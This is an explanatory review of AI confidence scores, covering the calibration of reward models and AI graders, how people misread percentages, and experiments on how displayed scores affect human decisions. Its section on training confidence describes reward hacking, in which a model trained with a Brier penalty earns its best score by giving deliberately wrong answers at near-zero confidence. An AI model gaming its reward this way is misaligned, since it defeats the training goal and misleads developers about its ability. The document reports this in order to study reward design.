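Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the gap between two responses' scores, fitting it on half of the benchmark and measuring the 2.76% error on the other half, so the figure doesn't describe WildReward's own scores. As with safety filters, recalibrating on such similar data probably gives a lower error than a company would see on its own traffic. The gap was still informative, since accuracy rose to 87% when the researchers kept only the pairs with a gap of at least 0.2, about half of them.

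The WildReward paper also tested comparisons across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undefined. Using 948 responses to different prompts, it measured how often a response that pleased its user scored higher than one that didn't. WildReward did clearly better than several Bradley–Terry models, as one would expect from a scale with fixed end points. But the test favoured WildReward, because its labels came from the same procedure as WildReward's training labels.

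WildReward's fixed scale measures user satisfaction. Users often object when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such complaints in their data. Without those corrections, the smaller version of WildReward scored the proper refusal higher in only 28.5% of the relevant test pairs, compared with 90.4% with them. Its uncorrected scores would have shown fairly well how pleased users were, but they would have been a poor guide to whether the chatbot had behaved well.

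The 5.18% error depends even more on its labels. GPT-4o and human checkers verified the labels, which were "bad", "normal" and "good". The model had learned from labels in the same three categories, assigned mostly by an AI system with light manual correction. The low error means the model's confidence matches this way of sorting responses. Someone with stricter standards for "good" would find the same scores too high.

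### Grades that a language model writes

Many developers skip the reward model and ask a general-purpose language model to grade a response out of 10, or to answer a question and state how confident it is. The model generates "8" or "90%" the same way it generates any other text, so a written "90%" isn't the result of a separate calculation.

A written grade also discards information. Suppose a model gives the token "8" a probability of 45%, "3" a probability of 40% and the other grades the rest. It will most likely write "8", and nobody reading the grade will know how close it came to "3". The ordinal reward model keeps more of this information by averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities. When its developers used only the most likely grade, performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many responses tied. But an average doesn't show how widely the probabilities were spread,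 so a response split evenly between 2 and 8 gets the same 5 as one that is clearly mediocre.

Anyone with an answer key can test whether a stated confidence of 80% is calibrated, but a grade of 8 out of 10 doesn't imply any frequency. The grade could be calibrated only if someone first defined what an 8 means, for example that 80% of experts would accept the response.

An answer key makes a large difference to AI graders too. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) asked language models 161 questions about laboratory images, such as gels and cell counts, and gave GPT-5-mini the correct answers to mark the responses right or wrong. Its marks matched those of human experts on 99.9% of 4,685 responses. This comes close to a measurement because the grader compares each response with a standard that experts had checked.

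The models that answered the questions did much worse. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right 26.5% of the time. Lau and colleagues warn that wrong answers in this field can sound fluent and plausible. Either model would be calibrated on these questions only if its stated confidence averaged 26.5%. If it wrote "90%" beside every answer, it would be overconfident by more than 60 percentage points. The top models also got all three attempts right on fewer than 17% of the questions, so on some questions the outcome changed between attempts. Asking a model the same question many times would show how often it gets that question right, a frequency that a safety filter with fixed settings can't provide. But that frequency would describe only the model's consistency on a question whose answer is already known.

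### Do AI graders respond to what they judge?

It is harder to say what a grade reflects when there is no answer key. Researchers have mostly tested whether grades stay the same when they should, for instance after a formatting change. Chen and colleagues point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading would pass such a test, so they also tested whether grades change when they should.

Seven AI graders scored whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning shouldn't affect the verdict, but changing "may reduce pain in adults" to "reduces pain in adults" should if the evidence is weak. The graders scored each version, and the researchers converted the scores into verdicts using a threshold, set so that each grader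 kept its verdict after at least 90% of the edits that shouldn't change it.

At that setting, the graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They did respond to the content, since a meaningful edit was about six times as likely as a harmless one to change the verdict. All seven graders detected when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases ("adults and children") more often than when it had been made more certain ("reduces" for "may reduce"), by an average of 12 percentage points.

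The 31.9% includes only changes that crossed the threshold, so a drop in grade from 9 to 8 might not be counted. The figure also comes from one kind of judgement, and graders may be more responsive when they check arithmetic or grammar. But a company that blocks or approves text at a fixed grade would also miss changes that don't cross its threshold.

High agreement with a benchmark doesn't rule this out. Chen and colleagues reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in each of five public sets from surface form alone. RewardBench's developers tried to prevent one such shortcut, choosing the longer response, by making sure the preferred response was no longer than the rejected one. As a result, choosing the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of the pairs.

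### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a language model to state more accurate confidence levels by rewarding accurate ones. The reward here is a formula that scores each answer, not a reward model's output. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. It also encourages guessing, since a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer.

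An obvious fix is to use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, as a penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how this can backfire. A model can earn the best possible score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence near zero. The table gives the average reward on a question that the model would get right 30% of the time if it tried:

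| Reward | Tries, states 30% | Tries, states 90% | Deliberately wrong, states about 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | −0.84 | 0 |

Only the third scheme makes trying and stating 30% the best choice. In general, if the model's chance of being right is $p$ and it states exactly that, its average reward is

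$$p - p(1 - p) = p^2$$

This is never negative and grows with $p$, so a better answer always has a higher expected reward. Doubling the penalty changes the result to $2p^2 - p$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer does better on those questions. Damani and colleagues had earlier proposed the third scheme and proved that it works. Tan and colleagues worked out the general conditions that a reward has to meet. In training runs, they found that deliberately wrong answers can appear on real sets of questions when a reward breaks these conditions, and that rewards that met them resisted the problem.

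Another approach, from Kalai and colleagues, lets the model decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Tan and colleagues prove that combining these scoring rules over the whole range of $t$ also rewards accurate confidence. By giving some values of $t$ more weight, a developer can choose whether the remaining errors lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. A hospital, for example, might prefer underconfidence.

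These proofs assume that every question has a definite set of right answers and that training can teach a model to state its chance of being right. They suit mathematics and factual questions, where Tan and colleagues tested them. For an essay or a judgement about harm, a developer would first need someone to decide which answers count as right, and the trained confidence would then be a forecast of that person's decisions.

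## What do people think the number means?

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead a reader who takes it for something other than a frequency. In interviews in March 2025, Warren and colleagues showed eight chatbot users mock conversations about a medicine's side effects. One version had "85%" under one of the chatbot's answers and "30%" under another. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One said the percentage gave the idea that "it's 100% accurate to what the source said".

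These readings call for different reactions. Suppose a ten-sentence answer has a confidence score of 85%. Someone who reads this as the chance of being right should allow for the whole answer being wrong. Someone who reads it as the share of the answer that is correct will expect one or two wrong sentences and trust the rest. Under the source reading, the source could still be wrong, and anyone who thinks the system has already checked its answer has no reason to check it. Several interviewees switched between readings within the same hour, so they may not have had a settled idea of what the number meant.

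Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. But the 85% was part of a design mock-up, so its apparent exactness came from the format. A few objected that a percentage is vague unless someone explains where it comes from.

Some used the number more cautiously, to decide "how much research I should put in myself", as one put it. This can work even for someone who misunderstands the number, as long as low scores tend to go with wrong answers.

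The eight interviewees were all between 16 and 29. A group that small can show some of the ways people interpret the number, but not how common each interpretation is. Better evidence on that comes from weather forecasting, where the public has seen probabilities for much longer.

### A 30% chance of rain

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities in autumn 2002 what a forecast of a 30% chance of rain means. Participants could answer that it will rain in 30% of the region, that it will rain for 30% of the time, or what meteorologists mean, which is that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's.

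About two thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most popular choice in those four cities was "30% of the time". One person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd." When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, some people said it gave the amount of rain, and several said it meant 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. That last reading is wrong for rain, but it closely resembles the documented meaning of Perspective's scores, which is a share of readers.

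Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the confusion on a missing reference class. Forecasters who announce "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" don't say what the 30% is a percentage of, so people choose a reference class that fits their own concerns. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Neither side noticed the misunderstanding until the psychiatrist changed the wording and asked patients how they had understood the original.

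The survey may overstate the confusion. When people answered in their own words, they often repeated that there was a 3 in 10 chance of rain, which is correct but incomplete. Some people may also have rejected the right option, "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow", because of its odd wording. Which reading people chose made little difference to what they said they would do. On average, those who chose the right one said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for the "time" reading and 51% for the "region" reading.

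Familiarity seems to help only slightly. People who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives were more likely to read them correctly, but the correlation was 0.2. People in Amsterdam, where the forecasts had been in use since 1975, did no better than people in cities where the mass media didn't use them. Official explanations could add to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website explained a 30–70% chance as rain being "possible" and also as rain "in some places", which encourages the "region" reading. A reviewer who sees a filter's scores every day might likewise get used to them without learning what they mean.

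Other researchers have found the same misreadings. Murphy and colleagues reported in 1980 that most of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, misunderstood a forecast of a 30% chance of precipitation. They concluded that people understood probability well enough but were confused about which event the percentage referred to. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes work by the psychologist Susan Joslyn in which some people took the percentage as the share of the area that would get rain, or the share of the time it would rain. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports that Joslyn's study questioned 450 college students, and that only about half of people know the correct meaning.

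The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that people misread forecasts. Gigerenzer and colleagues didn't test a forecast that named its reference class, so we can't tell from their survey whether naming it would solve the problem. Some Italian websites warned that a 70% chance doesn't mean rain for 70% of the time or in 70% of the region. People in Milan still chose those readings, but the survey didn't establish whether any of them had seen the warnings.

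### Reading uncertainty as a fixed amount

The two popular wrong readings, that it will rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region, both imply that it will certainly rain and that only when or where is unknown. Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error, in which someone mistakes a statement of uncertainty for a statement about a definite amount.

People can also misread ranges this way. Joslyn gives the example of a forecast high of 53 degrees, where the actual high might be anywhere from 49 to 56. Someone who saw only "49–56" could easily take the numbers for the day's low and high, and not realize that the forecast was uncertain.

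This explanation is compatible with the one about reference classes, since deterministic construal describes how people tend to read a forecast that gives no reference class. But the two suggest different remedies. If the missing reference class is the main problem, the forecast should say "on 3 out of 10 days like this". If people are inclined to look for a definite amount, it should also say that there may be no rain at all.

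Few experiments can detect the error directly, because researchers usually tell participants beforehand that a display shows uncertainty. People outside a laboratory often aren't told this, so the error may be more common in daily life than in experiments. However, *Decisions With Uncertainty* describes recent weather research as more encouraging than older work on how people reason with probability. People can benefit from having a number even if they misdescribe it, and the recent studies look for a benefit by comparing people who have uncertainty information with people who don't, instead of comparing everyone with a perfect reasoner.

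Reviewers follow the same pattern when they read a safety filter's score as severity. A score of 0.90 should leave them unsure whether the message breaks the policy, but they treat the message as definitely harmful and take 0.90 as the amount of harm.

### A percentage on a student's essay

AI-text detectors can create the same confusion between a share and a chance. Suppose a detector shows a teacher "60%" for an essay of 50 sentences. The developer may mean that the software classified 30 of the 50 sentences as AI-written, but the teacher might read the number as a 60% chance that the student cheated.

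The share of sentences flagged as AI-written can't be converted into the chance that the student used AI. If the software flags 30 of an essay's 50 sentences, it displays 60% whether each of the 30 scored near the maximum or just above the threshold. The flagged sentences also aren't 30 separate pieces of evidence. If a student's formal style happens to resemble AI writing, it could trigger the same false alarm throughout the essay.

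Another developer might use "60%" for the probability that AI wrote the whole essay. That number would at least be a probability, though it would still depend on how common AI-written essays were in the test data. Neither version gives the probability of cheating, which also depends on what help the teacher allowed.

### Do people believe the number?

A misreading matters less if people ignore the number. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Most wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure, especially about health (79%), legal matters (77%) and money (72%). But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They were more likely to look for other information online or review the chatbot's sources.

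The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability and some had only icons for sources. The rest showed the chatbot's confidence as high or low with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" next to the source icons.

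Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. The marking explained less than 1% of the variation not explained by other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.007). Whether the answer was right had an equally small effect, with right answers also averaging 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62.

The low-confidence average is the most informative of these figures. Anyone who took 30% as a measured chance of being right should have rated the answer below the midpoint of 3. The low-confidence average across all four formats was well above 3, and there was no sign that percentages affected these ratings differently from the other formats. Most participants must have judged the answers mainly by something other than the score, which counts against the idea that people always treat a displayed score as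 an established fact.

Before learning whether the answer was right, participants who saw a percentage trusted the chatbot less than those who saw a label, by 0.13 standard deviations. People can prefer a format without being reassured by it, so this does not necessarily conflict with the interviews. "85%" also makes a 15% risk of error visible, which "high confidence" does not.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large effect of 1.9 standard deviations. On average, trust rose by 0.45 on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

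Warren and colleagues also conclude that a confident mistake damages trust more than an unconfident right answer does, and suggest that cautious indicators may be safer. Their interviewees agreed, and one said of a confident mistake, "I'll be very mad." But that comparison mostly shows that people dislike wrong answers. The extra effect of combining high confidence with a wrong answer was statistically detectable but explained only about 0.1% of the remaining variation in trust, which is weak support for making indicators cautious.

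All these effects might be larger in practice. Participants saw a single screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to think about the indicator.

### What people infer when there is no number

Chatbots usually don't display a confidence score, so people have to judge from the text how sure the system is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those judgements with the models' internal confidence scores. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they asked a small version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

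Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's confidence score, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table compares their estimates with the model's scores. Ranking ability here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and questions | ECE of the model's scores (%) | ECE of people's estimates (%) | Ranking ability of the scores | Ranking ability of people's estimates |
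|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 10.4 | 26.4 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 15.4 | 29.1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 14.1 | 16.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In UC Irvine (2025), the university's account of the study, Steyvers calls the first difference the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap is the stronger finding because it was large for all three models, while the calibration gap almost disappeared on the trivia questions.

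The choice of questions also explains some of the overconfidence, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have been right about the model in general but much too confident here. This is another case of a changed base rate, and it can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

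Part of the reason seems to be that people responded to features of the text unrelated to accuracy. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations, and people were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The extra text didn't help them separate right from wrong answers. Their ranking ability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

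In the same experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded, regardless of its actual score. They then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the score, to estimate what would happen if chatbots always spoke this way. For GPT-3.5, the ECE of people's estimates fell from 26.4% to 15.0% and their ranking ability rose from 0.59 to 0.69. The other two models also improved. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's ECE was 20.3% and the ranking ability was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

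Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations sound too sure. Developers train chatbots on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already written its answer may also produce text that supports it. They didn't test either idea, and the models they studied are now several generations old, so the gaps could be larger or smaller today.

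People notice some differences in how sure a chatbot seems. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived genuine answers as more confident than invented ones, and invented ones as more confident than refusals. They didn't see a chatbot's definite answers as any more confident when it sometimes refused to answer.

### Crediting machines with more confidence than people

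Beliefs about AI also affect how confident a system seems. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) asked participants to watch another decision-maker and rate how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the decision-maker had to choose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. Participants believed they were watching a person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the researchers generated both sets of choices and response times in the same way.

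The robot's average rating was 54 and the person's was 46. The robot still rated higher when the researchers called it a "computer algorithm" and removed its picture (57 against 48). The difference was smaller for questions about which of two countries had more people (63 against 59). When the task was to name the emotion on a face, the machine and the person both averaged about 70.

Colombatto and Fleming attribute this to people's existing beliefs about accuracy. People may expect machines to be good at spotting patterns but not at reading faces. To test this explanation, the researchers showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made both 65% accurate and stopped telling participants which choices were right. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, with ratings of 59 and 55.

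So beliefs about accuracy can cause such a difference, but they may not account for all of it. The 4-point gap was about half the size of the gap between robot and person. That may be because a short demonstration changes beliefs less than years of hearing about computers, or because people also think of machines as more certain for other reasons.

Participants used speed as a clue, rating both humans and machines as more confident when they answered quickly. The gap between their ratings of the robot and the person shrank as they watched more decisions. Speed is a reasonable clue to people's confidence because they tend to hesitate when unsure, but it is a poor clue to a safety filter's, since the filter does much the same arithmetic for a message it scores 0.51 as for one it scores 0.99.

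As with the two algorithms, reviewers who saw a filter do well in testing could keep assuming it is just as accurate on real traffic.

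## How do confidence scores change the decisions people make?

Misreading a confidence score does the most harm when it changes a decision. To measure how scores affect decisions, researchers usually ask people to answer a question alone, then show them an AI's answer with its confidence score and let them revise their own. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

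### When every score is ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% of the photos right. A simulated AI got 70% right for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants practised on ten photos without learning the answers, said whether the AI seemed underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then judged 30 more.

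Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, no better than picking one of the three options at random. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. They had little chance of noticing, since a ten-point gap amounts to one photo in ten, and nobody had told them which answers were correct.

The researchers repeated the experiment with another 126 people, this time telling them at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also marked each practice answer right or wrong and reported the AI's overall accuracy afterwards. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the AI's advice raised people's accuracy on the 30 photos.

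| Average stated confidence (the AI was 70% accurate) | Recognised the mismatch, not told | Accuracy gain, not told | Recognised the mismatch, told | Accuracy gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 6.5 | 76% | 7.0 |
| 70% | – | 11.9 | – | 12.5 |
| 80% | 26% | 7.2 | 74% | 8.0 |

In the first experiment, people more often followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice and rejected the underconfident AI's correct advice. Either way, their accuracy fell by about five percentage points, or one and a half photos out of 30. The warning made people less likely to follow the overconfident AI's mistakes but also more likely to reject its correct answers, so their results hardly changed. They also rated its predictions as less trustworthy, although its accuracy had not changed.

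The warning might have worked better if it had been more precise. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Anyone who followed that example would have subtracted 20 points from scores that were only 10 points too high. The groups were also small, with 42 people each. Warning people about the overconfident AI produced a measured gain of 0.8 points, but the true gain could plausibly have been as much as 4, which would have made up most of the loss.

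### Confident when right, unsure when wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. A simulated AI suggested the right answer to ten of them and described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was "calibrated", but by only 2 points when it was "miscalibrated".

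Fregosi and colleagues call the AI "calibrated" when it is highly confident and right, or slightly confident and wrong. This is closer to ranking ability, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, than to calibration in the sense of confidence matching how often the AI is right. An AI whose confidence matched its accuracy perfectly could still make some confident mistakes, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of them as miscalibrated.

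The 20 points and the 2 points therefore describe a best case and a worst case, and any real system produces a mixture of both. In this experiment the mixture was almost even, with 8 calibrated answers and 7 miscalibrated ones (the AI was moderately confident about the other 5). The AI's confidence was therefore hardly more informative than a coin toss, but participants still relied on it. Fregosi and colleagues looked at people whose first answer was wrong and who then saw the AI's correct answer. On their measure, values above 1 mean that more people rejected the correct answer than accepted it. The value was 0.54 when the AI was highly confident and about 6 when it was only slightly confident.

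Showing confidence scores can lead to worse decisions than showing none. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify objects in 192 distorted images with help from one of three classifiers. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all its likely answers in darker or lighter green according to its confidence. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier but lowered them by 23% with the worst, which was much less accurate than people. With the worst classifier, it also made people more likely to abandon their first answer.

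The worst classifier was also the least well calibrated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy. It also can't fully isolate the effect of showing confidence, because the green shading suggested alternative answers that the other participants never saw.

These experiments involve two different faults in confidence scores. Li and colleagues raised or lowered the AI's average confidence, and someone who knew the size of the shift could correct for it by subtracting it from each score. The other fault is that an AI is more confident about its wrong answers than its right ones, and subtracting a fixed amount doesn't correct that.

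### Can people learn to correct a biased score?

People who work with a system for months might learn what its scores mean without anyone telling them. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched 50 short animations of moving coloured dots. After each one, they saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They found out immediately whether it was, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

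The AI was right half the time in every condition. The researchers made its confidence scores too high for some participants and too low for others. In a fourth condition they reversed the scale, so that the AI was usually wrong when its score was high.

| Condition | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
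| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people dealt with an overconfident or underconfident AI as well as with the standard one. Li and Steyvers describe what they learned with a formula:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Baseline trust, $b$, raises or lowers every estimate, and sensitivity, $w$, determines how much a change in stated confidence affects the estimate. Someone who took the AI's numbers at face value would have $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. Platt scaling uses the same formula, so participants seem to have adjusted the AI's confidence in their heads roughly as a developer would using labelled test data.

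At the start, the average participant had a $b$ of 0.60 and a $w$ of 0.69. They treated a stated 10% as 29%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%, so they overestimated the AI when it was unsure. After each trial, the model compares $v$ with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and moves $b$ by a fraction of the difference. If the overconfident AI gives 90% confidence and is wrong, $v$ is 0.89 and the difference is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. The average fraction for wrong answers in that condition was 0.46, so $b$ drops from 0.60 to 0.19. The sensitivity, $w$, changes in a similar way. By the end, $b$ was −1.9 and $w$ was about 2.8 in the overconfident condition, so people treated a stated 50% as 13% and a stated 90% as 99%.

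The reversed scale was much harder, because $w$ had to become negative. In that condition, 44% of participants were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Their average sensitivity had fallen to almost zero, so they had stopped using the confidence scores but hadn't learned to read them backwards.

The task was also easier than real monitoring because the AI's scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that someone who knew the best cutoff would have been right 97% of the time. Even the "standard" AI wasn't calibrated, since the distributions the researchers used imply that its answers at 70% were right more than 99% of the time. Participants learned a cutoff, which is simpler than learning that answers at 70% are right 70% of the time. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also told participants the correct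 answer after every image, 192 times in all, but showing the worst classifier's confidence still lowered accuracy over the whole experiment.

### Do overseers get this kind of feedback?

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would be harder with late feedback or none. Reviewers who work through a moderation queue can learn what high scores mean by reading the messages in it, but they get no feedback on messages that the filter passed. An update to the filter can also make what they have learned out of date.

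A reviewer's reading of a message isn't an independent check on an AI filter if they have already seen its confidence score. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's. A reviewer might therefore read an ambiguous message that scored 0.90 as a violation and count that judgement as further evidence that the filter is reliable.

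In some jobs, people learn the correct answer late or never. Most conditions that a chest X-ray can reveal have no definitive test, and where one exists, patients may get it only if the radiologist recommends it. In child welfare, some tools predict what will happen to a family over two years, and the caseworker's decision can affect the outcome.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Most of these experiments tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays of real patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

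The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing the radiologists its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The AI also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their diagnoses.

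In theory, extra information can't make a decision worse on average if the person combines it correctly with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists in their study made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI also says 40%. The odds for a typical patient are 1 to 9, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so each reading has multiplied the odds by six. If the readings were independent, the combined odds would be 36 to 9, a probability of 80%. But if both are responding to the same faint shadow, the AI has added almost nothing and the answer is still about 40%. Counting the same evidence twice turns two doubtful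 readings into a confident diagnosis. (The police investigation of Robert Dillon made a similar mistake by treating the witness's choice as separate from the software's.)

Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced its benefit. Its advice can do harm because radiologists ignore the overlap, and better calibration would not prevent that, since both readings of 40% can be calibrated. The paper concludes that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

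This conclusion applies to radiologists who make these mistakes as often as the participants did. Long experience with one AI might make the mistakes less common, but the participants would have had trouble learning to avoid them in ordinary practice, where they rarely find out whether they were right.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a child-maltreatment hotline used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the tool show the wrong score, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were paying attention to it, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova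 (2022) call overriding a wrong score a "corrective override".

This is among the most encouraging evidence in the field, since the staff were experienced and the decisions were real. But it may not mean that they could tell when a score was wrong. Staff also knew what the caller had reported. If they simply trusted their own assessment whenever the score contradicted it, they would override some correct scores but a larger share of wrong ones, because wrong scores contradict a sensible assessment more often.

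*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. For a randomly chosen subset of the reports, the caseworkers saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they usually explained it away, for example by arguing that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

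The caseworkers had some reason for caution. The tool showed, alongside the score, that only 35% of children who scored 20 out of 20 were likely to be removed from home, although that score sounds like near certainty. Ignoring the middle scores may also have protected the caseworkers from the radiologists' problem, since the AI's uncertain predictions were the ones that made diagnoses worse. But a tool can't correct people's mistakes if they accept its advice only when they already agree with it. The transcripts date from soon after the tool was introduced, so the caseworkers may have used it differently later.

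### When people hardly use the number

The quality of confidence scores matters less if people decide mainly on other grounds. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw two AI systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. The researchers listened to recordings of the discussions and noted the reasons players gave. Players based 54.8% of the decisions on agreement between answers, 35.0% on their own knowledge, and 2.2% on confidence scores.

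The players were right not to rely on the confidence scores, because when they chose by confidence, they were correct only 52.3% of the time. The systems came from different developers, and their scores weren't comparable. In one round, the question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. Without relying on the scores, the teams raised their accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7% after seeing the AI systems' answers. They also got better during the tournament at picking the right answer when the two systems disagreed. The 2.2% figure includes only reasons that players gave aloud, so confidence may have influenced the players in ways that the recordings don't show.

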